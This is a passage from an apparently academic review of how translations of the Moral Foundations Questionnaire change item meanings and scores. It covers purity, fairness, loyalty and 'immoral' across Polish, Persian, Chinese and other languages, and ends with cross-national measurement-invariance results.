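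The 2016 paper probably reports means converted to the 0 to 5 scale. Brzozowska and Prusak report median care scores of 5.17 among economically left-wing Poles and 4.33 among right-wing ones, and a score of 5.17 is possible only on a 1 to 6 scale. If the 2016 mean of 4.05 were also on that scale, the earlier sample as a whole would have scored below the later study's right-wing group, which is possible but unlikely.

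A cleaner test would randomly assign Polish respondents to one of the two versions, with the same answer options. Any difference in scores beyond chance would then come from the wording. Kelley and colleagues tested only their own version, and they say the effect of the 2016 changes on scores remains unclear.

### Adapting an item or translating it closely

Some content has to change if an item is to keep its point. One of the Moral Foundations Vignettes has the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. For their Polish respondents, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues turned him into the Polish ambassador in Germany. A close translation would have asked Polish women how wrong it is for a foreigner to mock his own country, which has little to do with their loyalty to Poland. (The choice of Germany brings in a history that Great Britain does not have for most Americans,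 so the adapted scene may also be a harsher one.)

Several of the 2016 changes can be defended in a similar way. The theory's loyalty foundation concerns loyalty to groups, so "to their group" specifies what the English item leaves open. "Have different roles to play" can describe how society is or prescribe how it should be, and only the second meaning expresses respect for a traditional order. Even the new title, "Moral Codes Questionnaire," has a local precedent in *Potoczne rozumienie moralności* (Wojciszke and Baryła, 2000), which described everyday morality in terms of five "ethical codes."

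Kelley and colleagues reply that if moral foundations are universal, a questionnaire should measure what is universal, not a local variant. This is not fully convincing, because Moral Foundations Theory also expects each culture to build its own virtues on the foundations, and the same concern may need different words to bring it out. Their objection to the evidence is stronger. With 224 respondents, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so an item can look weak by chance. And if an English item is ambiguous, fixing it only in Polish leaves Poles and Americans answering different questions.

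An adapted item can improve a questionnaire's fit and still bias a comparison between groups, because fit and comparison depend on different parameters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the English killing item has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of only 0.3, since many people reject the word "never" for reasons unrelated to how much they care about harm. The softer Polish item has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.6. It correlates better with the other care items, so the Polish scale becomes more reliable and may fit the model better. But a Pole and an American who are both at zero on the trait differ by 1.5 points on this item and by 0.25 on the care average. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the Polish answers alone, because adding a constant to everyone's answer leaves the correlations between items unchanged.

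The 2016 version is therefore a reasonable choice for research within Poland, and perhaps slightly more reliable than the revision. The revision is safer for comparisons with other countries, although its answer options and its two words for "authority" still differ from the English. Polish researchers can now also use the MFQ-2. In *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026) tested a Polish translation in three studies with 765 participants and found an acceptable fit for its six foundations.

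## Do "purity" and "sanctity" mean the same in other languages?

The six purity items cover several subjects even in English, so the fact that none of the ten Polish items Kelley and colleagues retranslated belongs to the purity foundation does not necessarily mean that purity is easy to translate. For three of the purity items, respondents rate how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone violated standards of purity and decency, did something disgusting, or acted in a way that God would approve of. The other three are statements that people should not do disgusting things even when these harm no one, that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural, and that chastity is an important and valuable virtue. A devout person who values chastity and God's approval but sees nothing wrong with harmless disgusting acts can end up with the same average as an atheist who objects to disgusting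 behavior but finds chastity outdated.

The foundation's two names also differ in meaning. In everyday English, "purity" can mean freedom from dirt, sexual innocence or freedom from sin. "Sanctity" means holiness, or the status of something people must not violate, as in "the sanctity of human life." None of the six items contains the word "sanctity" or is about the value of life.

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, trace how the English word "purity" acquired its meanings. In Puritan sermons it meant a perfect state of godliness. Theologians of the 1700s used it to mean resisting bodily passions. In 1888 John Harvey Kellogg, the physician and cereal maker, warned that impure thoughts and acts would ruin the body, mind and soul.

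### What psychologists have meant by purity

Psychologists adopted most of these senses. Gray and colleagues collected 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity and sorted the definitions and measures into nine themes. They left out another 27 papers that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire without defining purity. The table shows how common each theme was and which MFQ-1 items concern it.

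| Theme | Share of papers | MFQ-1 items |
|---|---|---|
| Things that disgust people | 87% | Two, on disgusting acts |
| Avoiding germs and contaminants | 82% | None |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78% | Chastity |
| The natural order | 55% | Unnatural acts |
| Respect for God | 51% | God's approval |
| Keeping the soul undefiled | 50% | None |
| Self-control | 25% | None |
| Being moral in general | 23% | None |
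| Freedom from immoral thoughts | 15% | None |

The item on purity and decency could go in several rows, because respondents have to decide for themselves what purity is. No item mentions contamination, although Atari and colleagues define the foundation as intuitions about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation.

About 96% of the definitions combined at least two themes, and 76% contrasted purity with harm, explicitly or implicitly. Gray and colleagues conclude that psychologists use "purity" for wrongs without an obvious victim. Such a category can include almost anything, just as "animals that are not cats" includes both worms and eagles. They therefore doubt that purity is a separate moral mechanism and favor a theory Gray helped develop, which traces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

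The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a definition of fairness that mentioned both equality and merit would also count as mixed. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes two studies that provide a better comparison. Psychologists use several scenes as examples of each kind of violation, and Americans rated how similar the scenes of each kind were to one another. The purity scenes averaged 2.27, compared with 2.76 for harm and 2.89 for loyalty. The purity scenes also fit the definition of their category less well than the other scenes fit theirs. However, some questionnaire items the review quotes, such as one about controlling one's desires, come from an earlier set and are not in the MFQ-1, so the MFQ-1 is somewhat less mixed than the review makes it seem.

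Supporters of the purity foundation have answered this criticism several times. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, defended purity against an earlier critique by Gray, using a case where the harm is hard to overlook. In a reply on the website of SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Haidt and colleagues objected that their critics had made the theory too rigid by treating it as if it required completely separate mental modules. If the modules may overlap, the theory is not refuted when people see harm in impure acts. Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, respond to a different rival theory, which explains puritanical morality through cooperation. They argue that purity is itself related to cooperation, and that evidence on how people moralize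 self-control does not fit a theory that reduces morality to harm or fairness.

Translators face a problem whichever side is right. If Gray and colleagues are right, the English word has no single idea behind it for translators to match. If the defenders are right, there is one underlying concern, but their theory also expects each culture to attach it to different acts. A close translation keeps the English examples, which may not fit the other culture.

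### Purity words in Hebrew, Polynesian languages and Mandarin

Other languages group ideas about purity differently. The biblical Hebrew word that Gray and colleagues transcribe as *tah-meh* means "ritually impure." A person can become *tah-meh* through idolatry, forbidden sex or eating impure animals, but also through menstruation, childbirth or contact with the dead. A woman who has given birth has done nothing wrong, and a ritual bath ends her impurity. In modern English, calling a person impure usually implies blame. If a translator used a ritual term in the item on "standards of purity and decency," some respondents would probably think of religious observance instead of misconduct.

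English took the word "taboo" from Polynesian languages. Gray and colleagues, drawing on an 1896 history of religion, list the dead, newborns, kings, criminals, food and personal property among the things subject to taboo. Taboo covers both what is too holy and what is too unclean to touch. An English speaker would associate a king with sanctity and a corpse with impurity.

According to a paper quoted in the review, the Mandarin phrase "a pair of dirty hands" refers to a person who steals. Physical dirt here stands for dishonesty, which Moral Foundations Theory would place under fairness. The English phrase "a clean record" is similar. A translator who replaced "purity" with an everyday word for cleanliness might therefore add a sense of honesty and lose most of the sexual and religious meaning.

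### The Persian questionnaire

These examples come from religious texts and ordinary speech, but for Persian there is also evidence from the questionnaire itself. Nejat and Hatami (2019), in *Psychometric Properties of the Persian Version of Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, analyzed the answers of 774 Iranians, in two student samples and one recruited through social media. They call the foundation *taqaddos*, a word from the Arabic root for holiness, and translate it into English as "sanctity." Their description of it covers bodily and spiritual pollution, cleanliness, sexual restrictions and forbidden foods, although none of the foundation's six items mentions food.

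The next table gives the short Persian labels that Nejat and Hatami use for the items, with literal translations. The loadings are standardized, so a value near 1 means an item is strongly related to the latent variable.

| English item | Persian label | Literal sense | Leans towards | Loadings in the three samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity and decency | *pāki va nejābat* | Cleanness and modesty | Cleanliness, sexual conduct | .70 to .74 |
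| Chastity | *effat va pākdāmani* | Chastity and "clean-skirtedness" | Sexual conduct | .61 to .80 |
| God's approval | *rezā-ye khodā* | God's satisfaction | Holiness | .64 to .70 |
| Disgusting but harmless acts | *moshmaezkonande-ye bi-āsib* | Disgusting without harm | Disgust | .49 to .58 |
| Something disgusting | *amr-e moshmaezkonande* | A disgusting matter | Disgust | .37 to .62 |
| Unnatural acts | *khelāf-e tabiat* | Against nature | Natural order | .30 to .41 |

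The Persian labels for purity (*pāki*) and chastity (*pākdāmani*) share the root *pāk*, "clean" or "pure," whereas the English words have no common root. *Nejābat*, the label for "decency," strengthens the link because Persian speakers often use it for sexual modesty, while the English word can also mean ordinary consideration for others. This may be one reason these two items have such high loadings. The Persian scale may measure sexual modesty and piety more than disgust.

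However, some evidence suggests that chastity is central to the scale in English too, which would count against wording as the explanation. When Atari and colleagues tested 19 new purity items on Americans, the chastity item correlated most strongly with the MFQ-1 purity score (.67), though that score includes a nearly identical chastity item, which raises the correlation.

In Nejat and Hatami's largest sample, all six purity items formed a group with several authority items, and the item about following society's traditions was the most closely tied to the group. They suggest calling the group "theological traditionalism". For these students, a high purity score seems to reflect attachment to religious tradition as much as a dislike of contamination.

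The item about God also differs between translations. The English version refers to acts God would approve of, the Polish version to not offending God, and the Persian label to God's satisfaction, a common expression in Iranian religious life. This familiarity might make the Persian item easier to agree with, though no study has compared the phrases.

The Persian moral term *qeirat* also combines elements of loyalty, care and purity, which the MFQ-1 treats as separate categories. In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Dehghani, Atari and Graham found in qualitative studies that Iranians attach importance to *qeirat*, which involves guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. They suggest that it may be an additional moral foundation in Iran. If Iranians see a woman's chastity partly as something her family must protect, their answers to the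 chastity item may also depend on how they feel about family loyalty, but the labels and loadings cannot show whether this happens.

### Acts that are wrong because they are "unnatural"

Atari and colleagues report that Dehghani and colleagues had difficulty translating one purity item, "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural." Dehghani and colleagues were comparing Iran with the United States, and their comparison failed at every level of invariance they tested.

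The difficulty probably lies in the English word "unnatural," which can mean artificial, abnormal or perverse. "Unnatural acts" is an old euphemism for homosexuality and other sexual behavior that people condemned, so an American who recognizes it will read the item as a question about sex. The Persian label means "against nature," which is accurate, but readers who do not make the sexual association may think of genetic engineering or the destruction of forests. Back-translation would be unlikely to reveal this difference, because "against nature" easily becomes "unnatural" again in English.

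The answers only partly fit this explanation. In the Persian samples, the item has the lowest average loading of the six. In the United States, its counterpart among the new items correlated at .63 with the MFQ-1 purity score, close to the figure for chastity, although here too the MFQ-1 score contains almost the same statement. In India the correlation was .41. But in a later analysis that combined 19 populations, the item's loading on purity was only .26, compared with .83 for chastity and .77 for admiration of people who remain virgins until marriage. Persian is therefore not the only language in which the item is a weak measure of purity. Atari and colleagues left it out of the MFQ-2.

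The item on unnatural acts also fits the theory less obviously than the one on chastity. People can object to unnatural acts because they believe God designed nature, think tampering with nature is dangerous, or find strange things repellent. In a religious society the first reason may be the most common, and answers may then correlate with those to the item on God's approval. Where people read the item as a question about technology, their answers should correlate more with environmental attitudes. The published loadings cannot distinguish between these predictions.

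### Purity as a set of practices

The theory took much of its idea of purity from Shweder's research in India, which dealt with particular acts. The Brahmins he interviewed, members of a priestly caste, thought it was immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. They believed the death had polluted the family and that the son had to follow certain rules until the ten days were over. People in Chicago saw nothing wrong with the same acts, though both groups condemned unjustified violence.

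Gray and colleagues point out that the Brahmins also believed the act had a victim, because if the son ate chicken, his father's soul might not reach the afterlife. When the Brahmins explained their judgments, however, they spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. Both sides of the dispute over harm can therefore cite the example as evidence. The example also reveals a problem with the item about disgusting acts that harm no one. Someone who believes that impurity injures the dead may not consider such an act harmless, and the English wording excludes the reason that matters most to them.

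An item about eating chicken after a funeral would be easy to translate word for word, but Americans would have no idea why the act might be wrong. The abstract phrase "standards of purity and decency" avoids this problem, but each respondent has to decide what it refers to. A Brahmin might think of mourning rules and an American of pornography, and if both mark 4, their scores will match even though they answered about different things.

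### How a change of subject affects the scores

Early data for the MFQ-2 give an idea of how much the choice of subject matters. Atari and colleagues gave 15 candidate purity items to 491 Americans, 380 Indians and 100 Iranians, who rated from 1 to 5 how well each one described them. The Iranians read the items in Persian. Atari and colleagues published the average rating for each item. Eleven of the 15 items fall into three broad subjects.

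| Subject | United States | India | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual conduct (5 items) | 2.17 | 3.40 | 3.26 |
| Nature and artificial products (3 items) | 2.43 | 3.49 | 2.54 |
| Sacredness and the soul (3 items) | 2.60 | 3.48 | 2.73 |

The Indians scored about the same on all three subjects. The Iranians resembled them on sexual conduct, but were close to the Americans on nature and sacredness. A purity scale with only sexual items would put Iran more than a point above the United States, while one with only items about nature would show almost no difference. The Iranians were unpaid volunteers who found the survey through social media, so the averages may not hold for Iran as a whole. Some of the gaps may also come from the translation.

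The ratings of chastity and virginity suggest that translation affected the answers. Americans rated the importance of chastity at 2.31 and admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage at 2.44. Indians also rated the two similarly, at 3.65 and 3.77. Iranians rated chastity at 3.60 but virginity at only 2.55. Perhaps the Persian word for chastity covers modest behavior in general, so people who accept sex before marriage can still endorse it. Or these Iranians may value sexual restraint but reject the rule against sex before marriage.

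The table also helps to predict how ratings would change if a translation changed an item's subject. Suppose a translator's word for "purity" suggests chastity where the English suggested something sacred. Judging by the averages, this would raise an Iranian sample's rating of that item by about 0.5 points and lower an American sample's by about 0.4. Researchers therefore cannot apply a fixed correction for a word with a more sexual meaning, because its effect depends on what the respondents think of sexual restraint.

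Other changes should mainly affect what an item correlates with. No study has randomly assigned people to different translations of "purity," so the following expectations are inferences from the meanings of the words:

- A word for physical cleanliness should raise agreement almost everywhere, since few people favor dirt. It should also weaken the item's correlation with religiosity and strengthen its correlation with worry about disease.
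- A word for a ritual state should tie the item to religious practice. Observant respondents would agree more and others less, so the average could stay the same while the correlation with religiosity rises.
- A word for holiness should have a similar effect, but it would depend more on belief than on observance.

People can also score low on purity because they care little about it. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to pay special attention to the purity items because purity may matter less to people in a secular country. If Germans do score low, the cause might be the German wording or German secularism. The factor loadings may help to tell these apart if only one or two items have unusual loadings, but not if most of the available German words for purity sound religious and shift responses to all the items together.

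## Do "fairness", "loyalty" and "immoral" have equivalents in other languages?

In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that no other language has an exact equivalent of "fair." Translators can foresee trouble with "purity" from its religious history, but "fair" is an everyday word that even small children use. Wierzbicka reports that it occurs 101 times per million words in a sample of spoken British English, compared with 33 times for "just."

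### Fair and just

According to Wierzbicka, "That's not fair" is a protest. The speaker assumes that people who do things together accept limits on how they treat one another, and objects that someone has overstepped those limits to another person's disadvantage. The speaker also expects others to agree. Equal treatment is only one of the rules people may have in mind. For example, an only child can call a father strict but fair if he forbids television before homework but allows it afterwards.

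English speakers use "just" and "fair" in different situations. They can call a king just and a teacher fair, but the reverse sounds odd. According to Wierzbicka, this is because justice comes from people who have power over others and decide what happens to them, while the rules of fairness apply to everyone who takes part, including the teacher.

Other languages don't divide "fair," "just" and "wrong" the way English does. In Polish, *sprawiedliwy*, the closest word to "just," can also describe a teacher or a parent. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what was *pas juste*, they mentioned cheating at games and cutting unequal slices of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator wrote "not fair," although English speakers would normally call a lie wrong or dishonest. German and Hebrew speakers have borrowed the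 English word "fair." So did Wierzbicka's daughters, who grew up in Australia speaking Polish with her and complained *to nie fair* ("that's not fair").

In 2009 the economist Bart Wilson drew on her book to suggest that some cultures may lack the concept of fairness, not just the word. The journalist James Surowiecki objected that English has no word for *Schadenfreude* either, yet Americans still take pleasure in other people's failures. The two also disagreed about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Wilson pointed out that average offers range from 26% to 48% of the money across cultures. But he also reported a range of 28% to 44% within the United States, depending on how researchers set up the game, so differences almost as large can arise among people who all have the word.

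The linguist Mark Liberman, who recounts this exchange in Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), takes Wierzbicka's scholarship seriously but doubts parts of it. She dates the phrase "fair play" to the end of the sixteenth century, but he found it in poems from before 1500, already used figuratively. He would also like her arguments in a more testable form.

Readers of his post offered counterexamples. A Slovenian speaker matched *pošten* with "fair" and *pravičen* with "just," though *pošten* also means "honest." One Swede considered *rättvis* an exact match for "fair." Another pointed out that the noun *rättvisa* means "justice," which caused trouble for the Swedish translator of the philosopher John Rawls. She translated his phrase "justice as fairness" as *rättvisa som skälighet*, roughly "justice as reasonableness."

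This evidence doesn't settle whether "fair" is unique to English. People can have a sense of fairness without a separate word for it, but they may still answer a questionnaire item differently if the word they read covers more kinds of wrongdoing. Two of the six fairness items in the MFQ-1 contain "fairly" or "unfairly," and a third is about justice. If a translator uses one word family for all three, answers to them will probably be more alike than they are in English. If the word also covers lying and stealing, more people should consider it relevant to right and wrong. Borrowing "fair" from English, as German translators can, avoids these problems, but a borrowed word may sound informal or remind people of sports. No published experiment has compared these options.

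### Equality and proportionality

People who share the word "fair" can still disagree about what it requires. Suppose two workers together earn $900 for a job, and one did two thirds of the work. An English speaker could defend as fair either an equal split of $450 each or a split of $600 and $300 in proportion to their work.

Atari and colleagues built the MFQ-2 to measure equality and proportionality separately. They define equality as intuitions about equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality as intuitions about rewarding people according to their merit or contribution. One equality item reads, "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." One proportionality item reads, "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money."

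People who score high on equality do not tend to score low on proportionality, even though the two items look like opposites. Atari and colleagues measured both in 19 nations, with about 205 respondents in each, and found an average correlation of .21. The lowest correlation was -.04, in Belgium, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The highest was .47, in the United Arab Emirates, where the two scores still share only about 22% of their variance. If the two were combined into a single fairness score, people with the same score could therefore want very different things.

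The reason the correlation varies is less clear. Atari and colleagues suggest that strong social norms and weak individualism may tie the two principles together. They also report that the scales are more independent in countries culturally closer to the United States, but this estimate (.40) is barely larger than its standard error (.32), so it could easily be due to chance. Response style is another possible cause, since a high rating means more concern on all 12 items.

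Vocabulary probably matters little here. Belgian and Swiss respondents answered in French and New Zealanders in English, and in all three countries equality scores were almost unrelated to concern for merit. Only one of the 12 items contains the word "fair." The others mostly describe who should get how much, so a French speaker can answer them without deciding what *juste* means.

However, the new items cover less than the English word does. All six equality items are about money, rewards or other resources. Rule-breaking, which is central to Wierzbicka's account, appears only in a proportionality item about cheaters getting caught. That item loads .29 on proportionality, compared with .72 for the item about hardworking people. Wierzbicka quotes a story in which a man takes a magazine from a boy, who shouts that it isn't fair because he found it. The boy is appealing to a rule about finding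 things, and the MFQ-2 has no item for such a complaint.

Psychologists already called proportionality "equity". In equity theory, which dates from the 1960s, the word means that people's rewards match what they put in. Its connotation has since changed in English, so Atari and colleagues avoided it. For the two workers, equity would once have meant $600 and $300, but some readers would now expect it to mean $450 each. An accurate translation of an older item about equity can therefore differ from what English speakers now understand by the original.

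### Loyalty to whom?

In a story from Australia that Wierzbicka retells, an Aboriginal woman named Ann asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Ann's daughter has been ill and she needs food. Janet gives her some of her own bread but won't open the shop, because everyone else has to buy their food in the morning. Ann regards Janet as a sister and thinks she is not being a good one.

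Wierzbicka tells the story to show that fairness, in the sense of the same rules for everyone, is not a universal value. In Moral Foundations Theory's terms, Janet is acting on fairness and Ann is asking for something like loyalty. But this is loyalty to a particular person, which a questionnaire about countries and teams might not measure.

The table sorts the loyalty items in both questionnaires by the person or group to whom one owes loyalty.

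| Loyalty to | MFQ-1 | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Showing love for one's country; pride in its history | Teaching children loyalty to their country; defending it; being upset by disloyalty to it |
| Family | Standing by relatives who have done something wrong | None |
| Group, community or team | Betraying one's group; being a team player | Loving one's community; pride when one of its members wins an international competition; loyalty within a sports team |
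| Leader | None | None |
| Not stated | Showing a lack of loyalty | None |

Neither questionnaire has a loyalty item about a leader or a friend. The MFQ-2 places leaders and parents under authority, with items about having a strong leader and obeying one's parents. This grouping follows the theory, but a language may group these ideas differently. In Mandarin, *zhongcheng*, the usual dictionary equivalent of "loyalty," is commonly used for loyalty to a country, a party or an employer, while devotion to one's parents has its own word, *xiao* (filial piety). A translator who uses *zhongcheng* in the MFQ-1 item about relatives may make family feeling sound like political allegiance.

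The item about showing a lack of loyalty is the most vulnerable to such differences, because readers must infer from the word alone who or what is owed loyalty. The Polish translators narrowed the item by adding "to their group." French and Spanish words could widen it. The French adjective *déloyal* often means dishonest or unfair, and the legal term for unfair competition is *concurrence déloyale* in French and *competencia desleal* in Spanish. A French or Spanish speaker who reads about a lack of *loyauté* or *lealtad* may therefore think of cheating a rival as well as deserting a friend. Answers to the item would then correlate more strongly with fairness than they do in English. The alternative French word, *fidélité*, brings marriage to mind.

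The MFQ-2 avoids this problem by naming an object in every loyalty item, but translators still have to find words for the objects. Russian, for example, has the neutral *strana* for "country" and the much warmer *rodina*, "motherland." More Russians would probably agree that everyone should defend the *rodina* than the *strana*, because defending the motherland is a familiar phrase from patriotic speech. "Community" is also hard to translate. The French *communauté* often refers to an ethnic or religious minority, so a French reader might take "Everyone should love their own community" as a call for separateness, whereas an American might think of the neighborhood.

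A high loyalty score on the MFQ-2 reflects patriotism more than anything else. Across the 19 nations, the three items about the country load on loyalty at .70 to .83, while the two community items load at .37 and .27. The sports team item loads at only .10 and is more closely related to authority. Atari and colleagues also tried an item, close to the one in the MFQ-1, about whether being a good team member matters more than expressing oneself, but did not keep it. People who would do anything for their relatives but care little about their nation can therefore score low on loyalty on the MFQ-2, and they might score higher on the MFQ-1.

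### Which acts do people call immoral?

Even the word "immoral" can change meaning in translation. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) examined its standard Chinese equivalent, *bu daode*, and checked the translation with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Sixteen students translated "immoral" themselves, and 15 of them wrote *bu daode* while the other wrote a variation of it. The remaining 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil," and all of them chose *bu daode*. By the usual standards of questionnaire translation, this is a very close match.

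In the first of three studies, 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese participants almost never mentioned it. They often mentioned spitting on the street, an answer hardly any Westerners gave.

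People may not have thought of murder, so Buchtel and colleagues gave 480 new participants a list of 26 behaviors and asked them to label each one "immoral," "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all." In Beijing, 70% called spitting on a public street immoral, compared with 11% of Westerners. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of Westerners. The other 58% in Beijing all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word," perhaps because they regarded murder as a matter for the law.

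In the third study, 443 Americans and mainland Chinese sorted the same behaviors and rated how harmful and how uncivilized each was on six-point scales. The table compares the behaviors participants called immoral with those they called wrong for other reasons.

| | Americans | Mainland Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| How much more harmful the "immoral" acts were | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| How much more uncivilized the "immoral" acts were | 0.69 | 0.84 |
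| Correlation between a behavior's harmfulness and the share of people calling it immoral | .92 | .27 |
| Correlation between its incivility and the share of people calling it immoral | .75 | .83 |

The Americans and the Chinese largely agreed about which acts are harmful (their average ratings correlated at .80). They differed mainly in which acts they called immoral. A researcher who asked them only which acts were "immoral" could easily conclude that the Chinese are less concerned about harm.

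Participants in Hong Kong read the same characters as those in Beijing, but their answers fell about halfway between Beijing's and the Westerners'. Buchtel and colleagues take this as evidence that culture, and not just the choice of word, shapes the answers. It also means that the connotations of *bu daode* vary from place to place, so a translation that works well in Hong Kong could mislead in Beijing.

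In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) followed up by collecting lists of examples from 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania. Some participants listed immoral behaviors and others listed "uncultured" ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese). The table shows the five most common examples of immoral behavior, with the share of participants who mentioned each.

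| English: "immoral" | Lithuanian: *amoralu* | Chinese: *bu daode* |
|---|---|---|
| Killing (82%) | Lying (46%) | Being loud in public (49%) |
| Stealing (78%) | Stealing (43%) | Littering (47%) |
| Cheating (42%) | Killing (38%) | Spitting (42%) |
| Rape (40%) | Violence (33%) | Cutting in line (26%) |
| Lying (33%) | Bullying (30%) | Cheating (25%) |

Seven of the ten most common *bu daode* behaviors were also among the ten most common *bu wenming* ones. The two English lists shared only one behavior, and the two Lithuanian lists shared three. Americans apparently separate immorality from bad manners much more sharply than the Chinese participants separate *bu daode* from *bu wenming*.

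Dranseika and colleagues also tested two other Chinese words that might translate "immoral" better. They asked 52 people about *bu lunli*, often translated as "unethical," and the answers often concerned wrongs within the family, such as adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents. Only two of the top ten answers matched the American list for "immoral." Another 58 people listed behaviors that are *bu hefa*, or "unlawful," and four of these matched the American list (killing, stealing, cheating and rape). *Bu hefa* therefore matched the American examples most closely, even though it is a poor translation of "immoral," since lying to a friend is immoral but usually legal.

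One objection is that this research treats the English word as the standard and measures how far the Chinese one departs from it. Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika (2017), in *"Bu Daode" Behavior in China and West*, had already warned against such asymmetry. A researcher who started from *bu daode* could just as well ask why English has no single word that covers spitting, cutting in line and cheating. Adding "uncultured" helps because researchers can then compare how each language separates two kinds of bad behavior, although this word too was chosen to pair with the English "immoral."

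A reviewer raised a different doubt, that lists of examples reveal only how people use words, not how they think about morality. Dranseika and colleagues reply that psychologists have long used such lists to study concepts. They also cite their own study *Moralization East and West*, in which participants judged scenarios that contained neither "immoral" nor *bu daode*. Chinese participants still treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. The difference therefore probably goes beyond vocabulary, but a difference in vocabulary alone would cause problems for questionnaires, because people's answers depend on how they understand the words.

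### "Right or wrong" in the instructions

The MFQ-1 does not use the word "immoral," but the instructions for its relevance items, which make up half of the scored items, use the similar expression "right or wrong." A translator into Chinese might reasonably treat this as a question about morality and use *daode*. Respondents in Beijing might then think of noise and litter, and rate whether someone suffered emotionally as less relevant than whether someone violated standards of decency.

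Plainer words do not completely solve the problem. The Chinese word *cuo*, like the English "wrong," can also mean "mistaken," and Buchtel and colleagues used two expressions for "wrong" in their answer options, *cuo de* and *bu hao de*, "not good." Wierzbicka would probably prefer the latter. As a review of her book in Australian Book Review puts it, she holds that "good" and "bad" are universal but "right" and "wrong" are not. (Dranseika and colleagues attribute a different view to her, that languages generally have words for right and wrong but some lack one for morality.)

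A mistranslated instruction can distort scores more than a mistranslated item. If the instruction lowered the three relevance ratings for care by one point each, the care average would fall by 0.5, three times as much as if only one rating fell by a point. A reviewer who compared only the items would miss the error.

An invariance test might reveal that the relevance items no longer match the judgment items, but with three of each kind per foundation, the ratings could not show which kind caused the mismatch. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format from the MFQ-2, mainly because it made the scales less reliable and confused some researchers. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, so translators don't have to find an equivalent for "right or wrong" in the instructions. They do need one for "virtue," because four of the 36 items describe compassion, caring for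 those who have suffered, obedience to parents and chastity as virtues.

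## Did translations of the original questionnaire pass the tests?

If translation changes the meaning of a word in the MFQ-1, answers to the item containing it may no longer correlate with answers to the other items of its foundation. In a 2018 study, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, psychologists at the University of Oregon, were the first to look for such mismatches in many countries at once. They planned to test the levels of invariance one by one, but they couldn't do so for most countries because the five-foundation model did not work.

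### Twenty-seven countries

Their data came from the Survey of World Views, a 2012 online survey that recruited people through universities and colleges. They used the 27 countries with at least 100 respondents, about 8,000 people in total, with national samples ranging from 139 in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. People in six of the countries (the United States, Canada, England, Kenya, India and Singapore) answered in English. People in the other 21 read translations that the survey team had checked by back-translation. The survey had room only for the 20-item short form.

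Iurino and Saucier divided the countries at random into three sets of nine, each with a similar spread of world regions. If the model needed changes, they could make them on the first set and check them on the others. Without such a check, a researcher who keeps adjusting a model until it fits may end up fitting chance patterns in one data set.

The first set of countries was the United States, Argentina, Taiwan, Malaysia, India, Germany, Greece, Kenya and Turkey. In all nine, the program estimated at least one correlation between two foundations to be above 1, which is impossible. Three of the nine had used the original English questionnaire, so translation cannot be the whole explanation.

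Iurino and Saucier then gave the theory a more favorable test. They removed the differences between the countries' averages, pooled the data, and looked for the five factors whose loadings best matched those published in 2011. Even so, by their count only 10 of the 20 items loaded highest on the intended factor. (By their printed loadings, only nine did, and a tenth, about caring for the weak, fell short by .01.) The loyalty items scattered the most.

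| Loyalty item | Loading on the loyalty factor | Highest loading | Where the highest loading is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing love for one's country | .88 | .88 | Loyalty |
| Pride in the country's history | .21 | .40 | Statements about authority, sex roles and disgust |
| Standing by relatives who did wrong | .06 | .36 | Statements about authority, sex roles and disgust |
| Betraying one's group | .20 | .47 | Relevance questions about purity and authority |

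The "loyalty" factor was thus mostly one question about patriotism. The items on history and relatives, which ask for agreement with a statement, grouped with other agreement items, while the item on betrayal, which asks about relevance, grouped with other relevance items. Of the five factors, only the one about fairness drew substantially on both formats. Question format apparently shaped the answers about as much as the moral concern did.

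For the second set of countries, Iurino and Saucier let each item count toward every factor on which it had loaded above .30. This revised model ran in China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine, but not in Canada, Nepal or Tanzania. The CFI reached the usual cutoff of .95 only in Morocco, and in Spain it was .79. They could then test for invariance among the 1,906 respondents from these six countries.

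| Level | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .870 | .065 | .065 |
| Metric | .819 | .072 | .131 |
| Scalar | .621 | .100 | .161 |
| Strict | .492 | .111 | .215 |

The CFI fell by .051 when the loadings had to be equal, and by .198 when the intercepts had to be equal too, far more than the .01 that Chen's rule allows. The first step looks better on the RMSEA, which rose by only .007, but the second does not. The intercepts, which matter most for ranking countries, were therefore the larger problem. The starting CFI of .870 was already poor, so it is doubtful that the questionnaire passed even the configural level.

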